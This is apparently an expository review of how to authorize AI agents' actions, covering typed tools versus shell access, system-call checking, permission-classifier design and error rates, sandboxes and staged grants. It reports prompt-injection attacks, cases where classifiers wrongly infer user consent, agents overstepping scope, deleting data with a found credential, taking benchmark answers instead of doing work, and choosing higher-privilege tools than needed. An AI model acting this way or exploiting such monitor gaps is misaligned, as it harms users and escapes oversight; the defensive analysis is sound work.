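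Typed-action authorization can handle a few simple shell commands, but agents rarely write simple ones. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed the calls that agents made to bash, a widely used shell, during simulated office work. Between 94% and 97% of the calls were composite, meaning that they chained commands together, contained loops or included whole scripts. In professional analysis tasks, the median call was 12 lines long. A rule that allows or forbids a command by its first word covers only a small part of such a call.

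Actions on a screen are no easier to govern. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab with 108 long computer tasks, found that clicks, terminal commands, keyboard shortcuts and waiting made up 80% of agents' actions. A click has two precise fields, its horizontal and vertical position, but no useful rule applies to either. Christodorescu and colleagues call it nonsensical to write policies at this level. They connect the difficulty to the semantic gap, security researchers' term for the problem that arises when a check runs where the information it needs isn't available.

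ceLLMate narrows the gap by checking web requests instead of clicks. But this method needs information from each website's developers, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard deriving rules for web requests from a user's task as an open research problem. Two other research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write a program for the whole task first, so software can analyse the plan before it runs. Both systems rely on tools with meaningful operations, so they don't make a shell easier to govern.

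A check on the visible page or application also covers only agents that use that interface. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs by two leading models.

### The cost of removing the shell

A company can avoid these problems by giving its agents only typed tools. To find out how much capability the agents lose this way, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with 174 tasks, four online services and 17 simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

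The researchers compared five interfaces. In one, programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that can loop and combine results but can act only by calling the typed tools. In another, the version with saved tools, the agent has a shell and a folder where it can keep scripts for later tasks. The scores in the table give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany (Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5) | APEX-Agents (Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5) |
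|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% / 45.3% | 41.1% / 39.8% |
| Programs over typed tools | 52.9% / 45.1% | 40.1% / 37.8% |
| Typed tools and bash | 67.2% / 66.3% | 47.2% / 45.5% |
| Bash only | 69.4% / 67.1% | 48.5% / 44.6% |
| Bash and saved tools | 67.1% / 66.4% | 46.9% / 45.9% |

Averaged over the two models, agents with only bash scored 24.6 points higher than agents with only typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). On TheAgentCompany, they fully completed about half of the tasks, compared with a quarter for agents with only typed tools. They were also cheaper; with Opus 4.8, a TheAgentCompany task cost an average of $0.37 with bash and $1.20 with typed tools. Adding typed tools to bash did not detectably change the scores.

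The loss was largest in software engineering, while in corporate law all five interfaces scored about the same.

The size of the gap also depends on the list of tools. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 for it. Of these, 54 operate the online services and six read, list or write files. None of them runs a program, so an agent couldn't test code it had changed. A tool that ran a project's tests in an isolated environment might close part of the gap.

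The results for programmatic tool calling also suggest that actions missing from the tool list mattered more than the inconvenience of making calls one at a time. Agents in this mode could chain and repeat typed calls as freely as a shell user, yet they scored 21.2 points below agents using bash on TheAgentCompany. About a third of their calls failed, however, which suggests that such programs are hard to write correctly and may explain part of the gap.

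*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the agent's usual set, bash with tools for reading files, and a single tool that runs code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points, although costs changed by up to a quarter. This shows that taking away a coding agent's file-editing tools hardly affects what it can achieve, so a rule on the editing tool restricts very little if the agent can also run code. Agents could run code in all three versions, so the experiment didn't test a list made up only of typed actions.

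Mak and colleagues recommend bash where a company can isolate the agent, and programs that call typed tools where security or compliance requires a fixed list. Such programs suit typed authorization because each action is still a typed call that an enforcement point can check, however complex the program is. On APEX-Agents, they scored 1.5 points lower than direct typed calls, a difference within the margin of error.

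But the study did not measure safety outcomes, so it shows what a company loses by removing the shell but not how much safety it gains. The only related observation is that, during development, some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's materials instead of doing the work. The team blocked those shortcuts before the runs it reports. The researchers also caution that their advice may not hold for later models.

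### Checking what a command does

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) lets the agent keep its shell and checks the requests that programs make to the operating system, known as system calls. A program has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Each call has an operation and a resource, for example "open this file for writing", so it is a typed action even though the command that led to it isn't.

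AgentBouncer intercepts system calls before the operating system carries them out. It can block one harmful step inside a command and let the rest continue. A separate program handles network traffic, because a system call for a connection shows only the numerical address of the other end. For web requests, this program can read the full web address and the content.

A single coding task led to an average of 28,167 decisions, far too many for a person or a language model to make one by one. AgentBouncer divides them up:

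- A fixed profile of 60 permissions covers what almost every task needs, such as running standard system programs.
- A language model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter, judges requests outside the profile. It considers whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it, and the less clear the need, the surer it has to be of the safety.
- A record of the arbiter's decisions answers repeated and closely related requests for the rest of the task.

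The profile made 96.7% of the decisions and the record nearly all the others. The arbiter had to judge about eight requests per task.

For the evaluation, an agent fixed real software bugs while under one of 340 attacks designed to make it damage the system, steal data or harm someone else. The agent also worked on 85 bugs without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
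|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| AgentSpec, with hand-written rules on commands | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile alone | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| All of AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Used alone, the fixed profile stopped every attack but also nearly all the work. Joos and Pradel conclude that a static policy can't specify in advance what diverse, open-ended tasks will need. A profile loose enough for every task also allows actions that are harmful in some of them. In their example, an agent asked to change the shell's settings has to add a line to a file of commands that runs whenever a shell starts, but the same change is suspicious if the user asked only for a documentation update.

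The 8.2% figure overstates the case against fixed rules. The profile did not let the agent write to the project it was repairing, and Joos and Pradel attribute the drop mainly to this. Every bug fix needs that permission, so adding it would probably have restored many of the tasks, but they didn't test a profile that included it. They also accept that a static policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The settings file is a better argument against fixed rules, because no single rule on that file suits both tasks. Rules derived from each task, like Progent's, could treat the two differently, but only if it is clear from the request which files the agent will need.

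AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent to an average task that otherwise took about a minute. With a different model in both roles, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time. The researchers tested only one agent, but that agent can run any shell command.

Most of the 36 successful attacks used steps that aren't clearly harmful in themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The arbiter also lacks some of the information it needs. It can detect that a program is trying to write to a file but not what the program will write, and it may not identify code as harmful if the harm occurs only when another system runs it later. Joos and Pradel suggest giving the arbiter more context, such as the content of a write, rather than making it stricter, which would also block work the agent needs to do.

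### Plans that are unfinished at the start

A phone app has a fixed purpose and fixed code, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no finished program.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an issue on GitLab. The agent reads the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and decides to summarize both. Most users would welcome this, but the agent has changed its task because of something it read, which is also how a prompt injection works. Christodorescu and colleagues would tell a helpful change from an injection by the source of the new instruction and by how much it changes the task. A typed rule can limit how much the task changes. For example, it could let the agent read any issue in the same project but write to none of them.

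Other tasks change while the agent works on them. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, an agent prepares purchase orders from requests in a team chat. A new message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted vendors. A program enforcing the original budget would then be enforcing the wrong one. Somebody with authority over the grant would have to update the rule, and the program would need a way to verify that the message came from that person.

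A request may also leave out information because it is stored somewhere else. In a reimbursement task from the same benchmark, the agent must recover the employee's details from an old report and match receipts in her email with charges at her bank. Forty-three of the 108 tasks depend on facts the instructions don't state. The user could have given the agent access to her email and bank in advance, but she might not have known the agent would need the old report.

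#### The four closure gaps

Armesto and Kolb divide what a request leaves unsettled into four closure gaps: meaning, evidence, method and authority. They use the request "modernize this service" (a service is software that other programs or customers rely on) to illustrate only the gap in meaning, but the other three gaps apply to it as well.

| Gap | Question | Applied to "modernize this service" | How to close it |
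|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What exactly is the request? | Which parts are included, which behaviour must stay the same, and which tests decide that the work is finished? | Ask the user |
| Evidence | On what grounds may the agent act? | Is the design document current, or has the running code moved on from it? | Find a current source and resolve any conflicts |
| Method | What procedure must it follow? | Which tools may it use, and how would someone undo a failed release? | Use approved tools and try the change in a test copy |
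| Authority | Who may permit it? | Who can approve a release that might interrupt the service for customers? | Seek approval, or stop |

A more capable model doesn't necessarily close these gaps. It might rewrite the service well in a new programming language when the company wanted only to replace an outdated component. Armesto and Kolb use the term "misclosure" for work that would pass a reasonable test of competence but that nobody can approve because part of the request was never settled. They predict that for tasks with large gaps, settling the open points will help more than giving the model more reasoning time. Their paper is conceptual, and they haven't tested this prediction.

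They define each gap as a probability:

gap = 1 − Pr(this part of the request is specified well enough for the action).

An agent may act alone if the probability that the action satisfies all four kinds of condition reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for editing a test copy and 0.99 for releasing the new version to customers. If each condition holds with probability 0.95, and the four are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

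0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

The agent could then edit the test copy but not release the new version. A careful manager delegates in the same way, allowing more freedom where mistakes do little harm.

The 0.95 is difficult to obtain. Armesto and Kolb suggest watching for signs such as conflicting sources or repeated requests for clarification, but acknowledge that these are only stand-ins for the gaps. If a language model estimates the probability, a program can compare the estimate with 0.99 but cannot check the estimate itself. The decision then depends on the model's judgement, even though the final comparison looks like a typed rule.

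A question that seemed settled can also reopen. Halfway through the work, the agent may discover that another department's software relies on an undocumented feature of the old service. The user then has to reconsider which behaviour must stay the same, so a grant for such a task has to let the agent return to the user.

### Free content in typed fields

Suppose a company lets an agent email an approved supplier about a late delivery. The agent writes, "If you can deliver by Friday, we'll accept the higher price." The operation and recipient are both permitted, and the message body is text, as the schema requires. But the agent has offered to pay more, which nobody authorized.

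A rule can limit an amount to a range, but a rule against promises would have to describe every message that contains one, and no list of words or patterns can do that. For example, "That works for us" accepts an offer if the previous message made one, and otherwise may mean very little. A supplier could reasonably rely on such a message even if the company never meant its agent to negotiate.

Disclosure is easier to prevent when a program can detect the confidential information. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, a user asked an agent to upload a project to GitLab, and the agent included a file containing a secret key for another service. The operation and the destination were both correct. Such keys often have a recognizable format, so a program can scan an upload for them. Confidential merger plans have no standard format, so a scan would miss them unless someone had specified what to look for.

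Email is the most obvious place for free-form content, but other actions carry it too. A payment has a reference line, a file has a name, and a web search sends the agent's query to another company. An agent that searches for a rival's name together with the word "acquisition" may reveal a plan without writing to anyone.

A company can require the agent to use a template or have a person approve the exact wording. It can also control what the agent reads, since an agent that has never opened the merger file can't quote from it. Limiting what the agent reads protects secrets, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making promises, which require no confidential information. It also doesn't help when the task requires the agent to both use a confidential document and write to an outsider.

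The remaining option is to read the content before it leaves. AgentBouncer's arbiter can do this for web requests. One of the attacks tried to send a system configuration file to an outside server, and the arbiter denied the transfer each time. But the arbiter relies on a model's judgement, and a promise in polite business language would be harder to recognize than a system file going to an unknown server.

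### Recasting open tasks as typed steps

Still, a request can be vague and the work unpredictable even when every action the agent takes is typed. Armesto and Kolb turn the vague rebooking request into a short series of steps, such as retrieving the booking, searching for flights, holding a fare and drafting a notification. Mak and colleagues used a short list of 60 tools for 174 quite different tasks, including screening job applications against requirements posted in a chat, though agents completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

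The reply is most convincing when the agent does the open-ended part of the work in a draft or test copy, so the company needs precise rules only for the steps that affect anything outside it.

#### Modernizing a service

Software development already has most of the necessary steps. The agent can read the project, create a branch (a separate copy of the code), edit the files there, run the tests and propose merging the changes into the project. A person or program can then decide whether to merge the branch and release the result. Mak and colleagues' list includes typed tools for most of these steps, such as creating a branch, proposing a merge and creating a release. The main exception is running the tests.

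The rules are easy to write. The agent may work freely on branches of this one project. A named reviewer has to approve the merge, and a release requires an approval and a full set of passing tests. The tests have to run arbitrary code, but they can run in an isolated environment with no access to customers' data or the company's credentials. Under these rules, a bad decision by the agent before the merge mostly wastes time and computing power.

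Modernizing a service usually means replacing old software packages, which complicates this arrangement because installing a package can run code written by strangers. The company could allow packages from an approved list, but the agent may discover that it needs an unlisted one. Adding that package widens the grant, so someone with authority over the grant should approve it.

The code remains free content, and tests written for the old service may not cover everything customers rely on. If the agent also wrote the new tests, a pass is weaker evidence. Somebody still has to read the changes, and a complete rewrite may be too large to review closely. The typed steps contain the task well, but they would allow a minor update and a rewrite in another language equally, because neither the branch nor the merge specifies what "modernize" meant.

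#### Leaving a contract early

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out whether the company can leave its cleaning contract early and, if not, to get better terms. For the first half, the agent needs to read the contract and related correspondence and write a memo. Two rules are enough for this research: the agent may read one folder and save a document in another.

Judging by Mak and colleagues' results for corporate law, this restriction should have little downside, but it also prevents few of the likely mistakes. With all five interfaces, agents failed on APEX-Agents mainly because they omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules or got numbers wrong. A memo that gives the wrong notice period would satisfy both rules. The harm comes later, if the manager relies on the memo and cancels too late.

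The second half is a negotiation. The company could replace free-form email with an offer form that has fields for monthly price, contract length and notice period. A program would check that the price is at most $900 and the contract is no longer than a year, then write the message from a template stating that nothing is binding until the manager signs. The agent could no longer carelessly make a promise or reveal the company's plans in an email.

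This might work well with a supplier that only wants to discuss price. But suppose the supplier replies that it could charge less if its staff cleaned at night, or if the company recommended it to a neighbouring firm. The form has no field for either proposal, so the agent could ignore them or pass them to the manager. The company could add a field for night work, but it can't foresee every useful proposal, and a field for "other terms" would bring back free text.

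The permitted offers also give the supplier information. If the agent offers $800, then $850, then $900, each offer satisfies the rule, but the supplier may guess that the company will go higher. The supplier may also have been willing to accept $820. The limit caps what the company pays but doesn't ensure that the agent negotiates well.

The software task is easier to govern because the agent works in private and its result passes through a single checkpoint before release. In a negotiation, every message reaches the other side immediately. The company can add a checkpoint by having the agent draft each message and the manager send it, but a ten-round negotiation would then interrupt her ten times to read and approve a message.

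## What governs the actions that no rule lists

When no rule matches an action, a system can refuse it, prompt a person or use a model to decide. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code mode for each option. One mode denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, manual mode shows the prompt, and auto mode uses an action classifier to decide. A fourth mode runs almost every call, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

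Refusing unlisted actions works for a script whose author knows its steps in advance, but it would block many of the shell commands that open-ended work requires. Prompting the user lets the work continue, but people stop reading the prompts. Auto mode is meant to avoid both problems, and Anthropic has published a good deal about its design and errors.

### The order of decisions in auto mode

Fixed rules decide first, and the classifier handles what they leave over:

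1. Deny rules block a matching call, and ask rules send it to the user. Users and companies write both kinds, and deny rules apply in every mode.
2. Claude Code allows a call if it matches a narrow allow rule, such as one for running a project's tests. It also allows built-in tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and edits to files in the project folder, which developers can review later through version control.
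3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier has its own rules, which Anthropic and its customers write in ordinary English. Anthropic's documentation ranks them. A hard deny, such as the built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders, applies whatever the user wants. A soft deny covers destructive actions such as a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A written exception can lift a soft deny. So can a user who asks for that exact action, as in "force-push this branch", but a general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough.

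This ranking resembles the decision function in *Mandato*, except that a model applies it. Even a hard deny depends on the model recognizing that an action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic therefore tells companies to write an ordinary deny rule, which the software enforces before the classifier runs. Anthropic also warns that a developer's own exception can override a company's soft deny. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

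Auto mode suspends allow rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule permitting any Python program. Many users have written such rules, and if they stayed in force, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules stay in force by default, though a company can suspend those too, which delays every shell command.

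### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the software removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes the results of earlier calls because they may contain an attacker's text. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like a prompt injection.

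Hiding the results keeps the classifier from checking how the agent chose its target. In one incident at Anthropic, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the shared-cluster job whose name seemed closest. A classifier that can't see the list of jobs can't distinguish a job the agent found through a search from one it made up. Its instructions therefore treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user confirms it, so auto mode would block this deletion.

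When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and the results, it became worse at catching overeager actions, Anthropic's term for overreach by an agent that is trying to help. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's request to judge whether an action is authorized, just as a person reading an approval prompt does.

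By August 2026, Anthropic had also given the classifier some facts that ordinary software looks up. The classifier receives the state of the project's files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's status, public or private, before the agent uploads code. A typed rule on refunds relies on the order record in the same way, but in the classifier's case a model decides what the facts imply.

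### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it at more length and can overrule the first. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
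| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the mistaken blocks, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff to keep interruptions rare. Even at a 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks, a session of 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one if the errors were independent. This is why a block gives the agent a reason and lets it keep working instead of ending the session.

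The 17% figure comes from 52 actions, of which about nine got through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes changes to a project), the classifier took this as permission for a force push.

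Zhou and Zhang identify a similar problem with answers that look like approvals. A workflow might accept only a "yes" or "no" from a document on whether a draft is ready for outside release. That format keeps any other instructions in the document from reaching the agent, but a "yes" could still release confidential data. The system also has to check that whoever wrote the "yes" was entitled to approve the release. A program can check an approver's identity against a list, whereas auto mode's classifier has to infer consent from a conversation.

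Anthropic's later figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. In August 2026, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of the attacks to guide its changes, but Apollo also used a set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

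Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance to prompt injection than of the classifier's effectiveness.

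Independent results are less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate well above 17%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an attack published in late August succeeded in most trials against Opus 5, one of the models in the Trajectory Labs test, though the number of trials was small.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

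A command that no rule covers does less harm if the agent can't reach anything valuable. Developers can't assume that a model will keep to its limits, even if it is very capable. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Limits on resources apply however the model behaves, as long as the software that enforces them works.

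A sandbox, or isolated environment, limits which files and programs the agent can use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code's sandbox isolates shell commands from the network and the rest of the file system, and that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. The check only compares file paths, so nobody has to work out what a command is for. The agent can still delete the project inside that folder, however. Anthropic considers sandboxes laborious to maintain because each new capability needs configuration and some work needs access to the outside. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the company still recommended using auto mode in a sandbox when the feature launched.

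A restricted network lets the agent contact only listed services. This prevents it from sending files directly to an unknown server but doesn't control what it sends to a listed one. A company's code host, for instance, may hold both private and public projects. The list would allow an upload to either, so Anthropic has the classifier consider the destination too.

Credentials can also expire quickly. Ibrahim and Li propose grants with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", which a program tests at every request. An email agent might be allowed to read a mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network. An expiry time limits how long a forgotten or stolen credential stays useful, but not what the agent does before then. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's data with one call, so an expiry time would have helped only if the token had expired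 before the agent found it. Any data the agent copied also remains after the credential expires, and needs its own controls.

#### Workspaces that can undo a command

A reversible workspace lets a system inspect a command's effects before accepting them. Wu, Chen and colleagues built one called Caper (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). It saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment with its own files), runs the command in the container, and withholds the output from the agent. Software then compiles a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

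Wu and colleagues describe a user who wants to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a routine pair of commands whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project, "make clean" deletes only the build files. In another, it deletes the source code and its history. Anyone reading only the command would have to treat the two cases alike, but Caper's report shows the difference.

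The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode running on a substitute classifier model. On 682 tasks from SABER, a public benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys files. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of these, and the other systems in at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the same command was harmless.

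Better evidence therefore improved the model's judgement considerably, but decisions still depend on that judgement, and it is still sometimes wrong. The workspace also can't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email or a payment, so Caper disables the network during the trial run. That works for compiling a program, but not for a task that consists of contacting people.

### Exploring before asking for more

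These limits are hard to set before anyone knows what the task needs. An agent may have to inspect several resources before it can tell which permissions a plan requires, but inspecting them usually takes less access than carrying out the plan. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest authorizing a task in stages. The principal first permits limited exploration, and the agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has before it requests more.

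Suppose a developer at a travel company writes, "Customers aren't getting their booking confirmations. Find out why and fix it." She lets the agent read the code and the mail log, and edit a copy of the project. The agent finds that the program fails whenever a customer's name contains an accented letter, and that 300 confirmations have gone unsent since Monday. It considers two plans:

| Plan | Permissions it needs | Within the grant? |
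|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | Read the code and log, edit the copy | Yes |
| Switch to an outside mail provider | The same, plus sending customers' addresses to another company | No |

The agent should choose the repair if it is good enough. The repair won't deliver the 300 missing confirmations, so the agent asks separately for permission to send them. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the agent state in such a request what extra access it would gain and whether a less intrusive option exists. They would also treat several calls that carry out one approved decision as a single request, so the developer wouldn't have to approve 300 messages one by one.

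Claude Code's plan mode resembles the first stage. While preparing a plan, the agent can read files and run commands that the classifier approves.

Exploration is also risky, because the mail log contains customers' names and addresses, and any text the agent reads may include a prompt injection. The first grant should therefore let the agent read only the log and the project, not everything the developer can read.

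### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

Staged grants would matter less if agents reliably chose the narrowest tool that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of their 544 scenarios offered six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and human reviewers had checked that any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed with simulated temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that were unrelated to their privileges.

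A scenario counted as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while a narrower one remained untried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the rates may be out of date.

The tendency to switch to broader tools after failures may be more lasting. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in five scenarios, switched after trying one narrower tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. Switching after two failures isn't obviously unreasonable. But the PocketOS agent also turned to a broad token after a credential problem, and an agent that behaves well in a test where everything works may behave differently when a service is down.

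Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training made two models much more likely to refuse harmful requests but had little consistent effect on their choice of tools. One model's over-privileged rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompt instructions helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training aimed directly at the problem reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% of scenarios.

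All six tools were available in every scenario, so a rule that allowed any available tool would have permitted all of these choices. A principal who wants the agent to use the calendar tool should leave out of the grant the tool that opens the whole workspace, or require approval for it. Software can enforce either restriction, and a temporary error wouldn't change the result. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught this, but checking the role against a list of permitted roles would have caught it without any judgement.

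### Grants written in prose

Some of what a principal wants can't be expressed as a list of tools or roles. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares about supervising her students and would object to this pattern, though no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

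They propose that the principal write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four parts, which the table applies to this example:

| Part of the agenda | For the correspondence agent | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail and keep the calendar workable | Very little beyond whether mail went unanswered |
| Boundaries | Don't send unpublished manuscripts outside the group | The recipient and the file, if manuscripts have a known location |
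| Considerations | Supervision matters more than publicity | Only a stand-in, such as the share of students' requests declined |
| Escalation triggers | Ask when a case is new or uncertain, or when refusals form a pattern | Counts and thresholds, but not whether a case is really new |

A program could detect the pattern of refusals if each request were labeled by sender. If students made 20% of the requests and received 60% of the refusals, the program could pause the agent and alert the group leader. It couldn't determine whether the refusals were justified, since the students might all have asked for the same busy afternoon. This check is a cumulative limit used as an alarm, and it works only for patterns that somebody thought to count.

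Baum and colleagues don't want the agenda reduced to a closed list of rules, because a new fact can reverse what a consideration implies. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but perhaps not if the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator of the group leader. A rule could include that exception once someone had noticed it. They propose that the group leader repeatedly review what the agent did, find such cases and revise the agenda.

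The paper is philosophical and reports no tests. It accepts that current systems may not be able to follow such an agenda reliably, and argues that if they can't, companies should postpone high-risk uses. Auto mode already uses prose in a limited way. Anthropic's documentation has companies describe their trusted servers, forbidden actions and exceptions "the way you would describe your infrastructure to a new engineer". A prose boundary can cover actions that nobody listed, but the principal can't calculate in advance exactly what it allows. If she can identify the forbidden files and recipients, she should write that part as a typed rule and use prose for the rest.

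### One repair through every layer

Some companies already combine fixed rules, classifiers and human review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers, which Anthropic presumably chose because they were satisfied. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders. Gusto, a software company, sends calls to outside tools through a proxy that restricts permissions before the classifier runs, and one of its engineers checks each call by hand when he works on live systems. At Garner Health, a manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

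Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block by the classifier. Mistaken blocks alone could account for this, since at the 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks, about 10% of 26-call sessions would include one even if no action were dangerous. Vorwerck takes the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, but it is weak evidence unless someone also checks how many of the blocks were right.

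The case of the missing booking confirmations shows how the layers could work together. Suppose the travel company runs the agent in a container that can reach only its code host, its approved package registry and the mail log. Suppose the company has also added a trial-run check like Caper's and an ask rule for pull requests.

| Step | What decides | Fixed rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code | The built-in list of read-only tools | Fixed rule |
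| Read the mail log | A credential that allows reading this log for one hour | Fixed rule |
| Run the mail program on invented bookings | The classifier, then the model that reads the trial-run report | Judgement, inside a container that can't send mail |
| Choose the repair over a new mail provider | A comparison of permissions, then the agent's view of whether the repair is good enough | Fixed rule, then judgement |
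| Edit the program | The rule for files in the project folder | Fixed rule |
| Install a testing package that the project doesn't yet use | The network list for the source, and the classifier for the package | Both |
| Open a pull request | The ask rule, then the developer | A fixed rule that calls for judgement |
| Release the repair | A gate that requires passing tests and a named reviewer's approval | Both |
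| Send the 300 missing confirmations | The developer, then a rule on recipient, template and number | Judgement, then fixed rule |

If both models wrongly approve a harmful command in the third step, the damage stays in the container, and the developer loses the agent's work and starts again from the original project. No customer receives a test message, because the container has no route to the mail server. The log is harder to protect. Its credential limits which data the agent can read and for how long, but once the agent has read the names, only the network list and the classifier can stop the agent from sending them to the code host in a test file.

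The agent could also repair the program badly, for example by making it skip every customer whose name contains an accented letter. The program would no longer crash, the edit would stay inside the project, and the tests would pass if none of them used such a name. Every fixed rule in the table would allow this change. The developer or the reviewer would have to notice it when reading the pull request, perhaps with help from a written purpose such as "every customer with a booking gets a confirmation". A programmer can turn part of that purpose into a test that compares the number of bookings with the number of messages.

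The last step is again an ordinary typed action. After the developer approves the expansion, a program can check that each message uses the standard template, goes to the address on the booking and is one of the 300 unsent confirmations. The program also has to record each booking as it sends the message, so that a retry after a timeout doesn't send the customer a duplicate.
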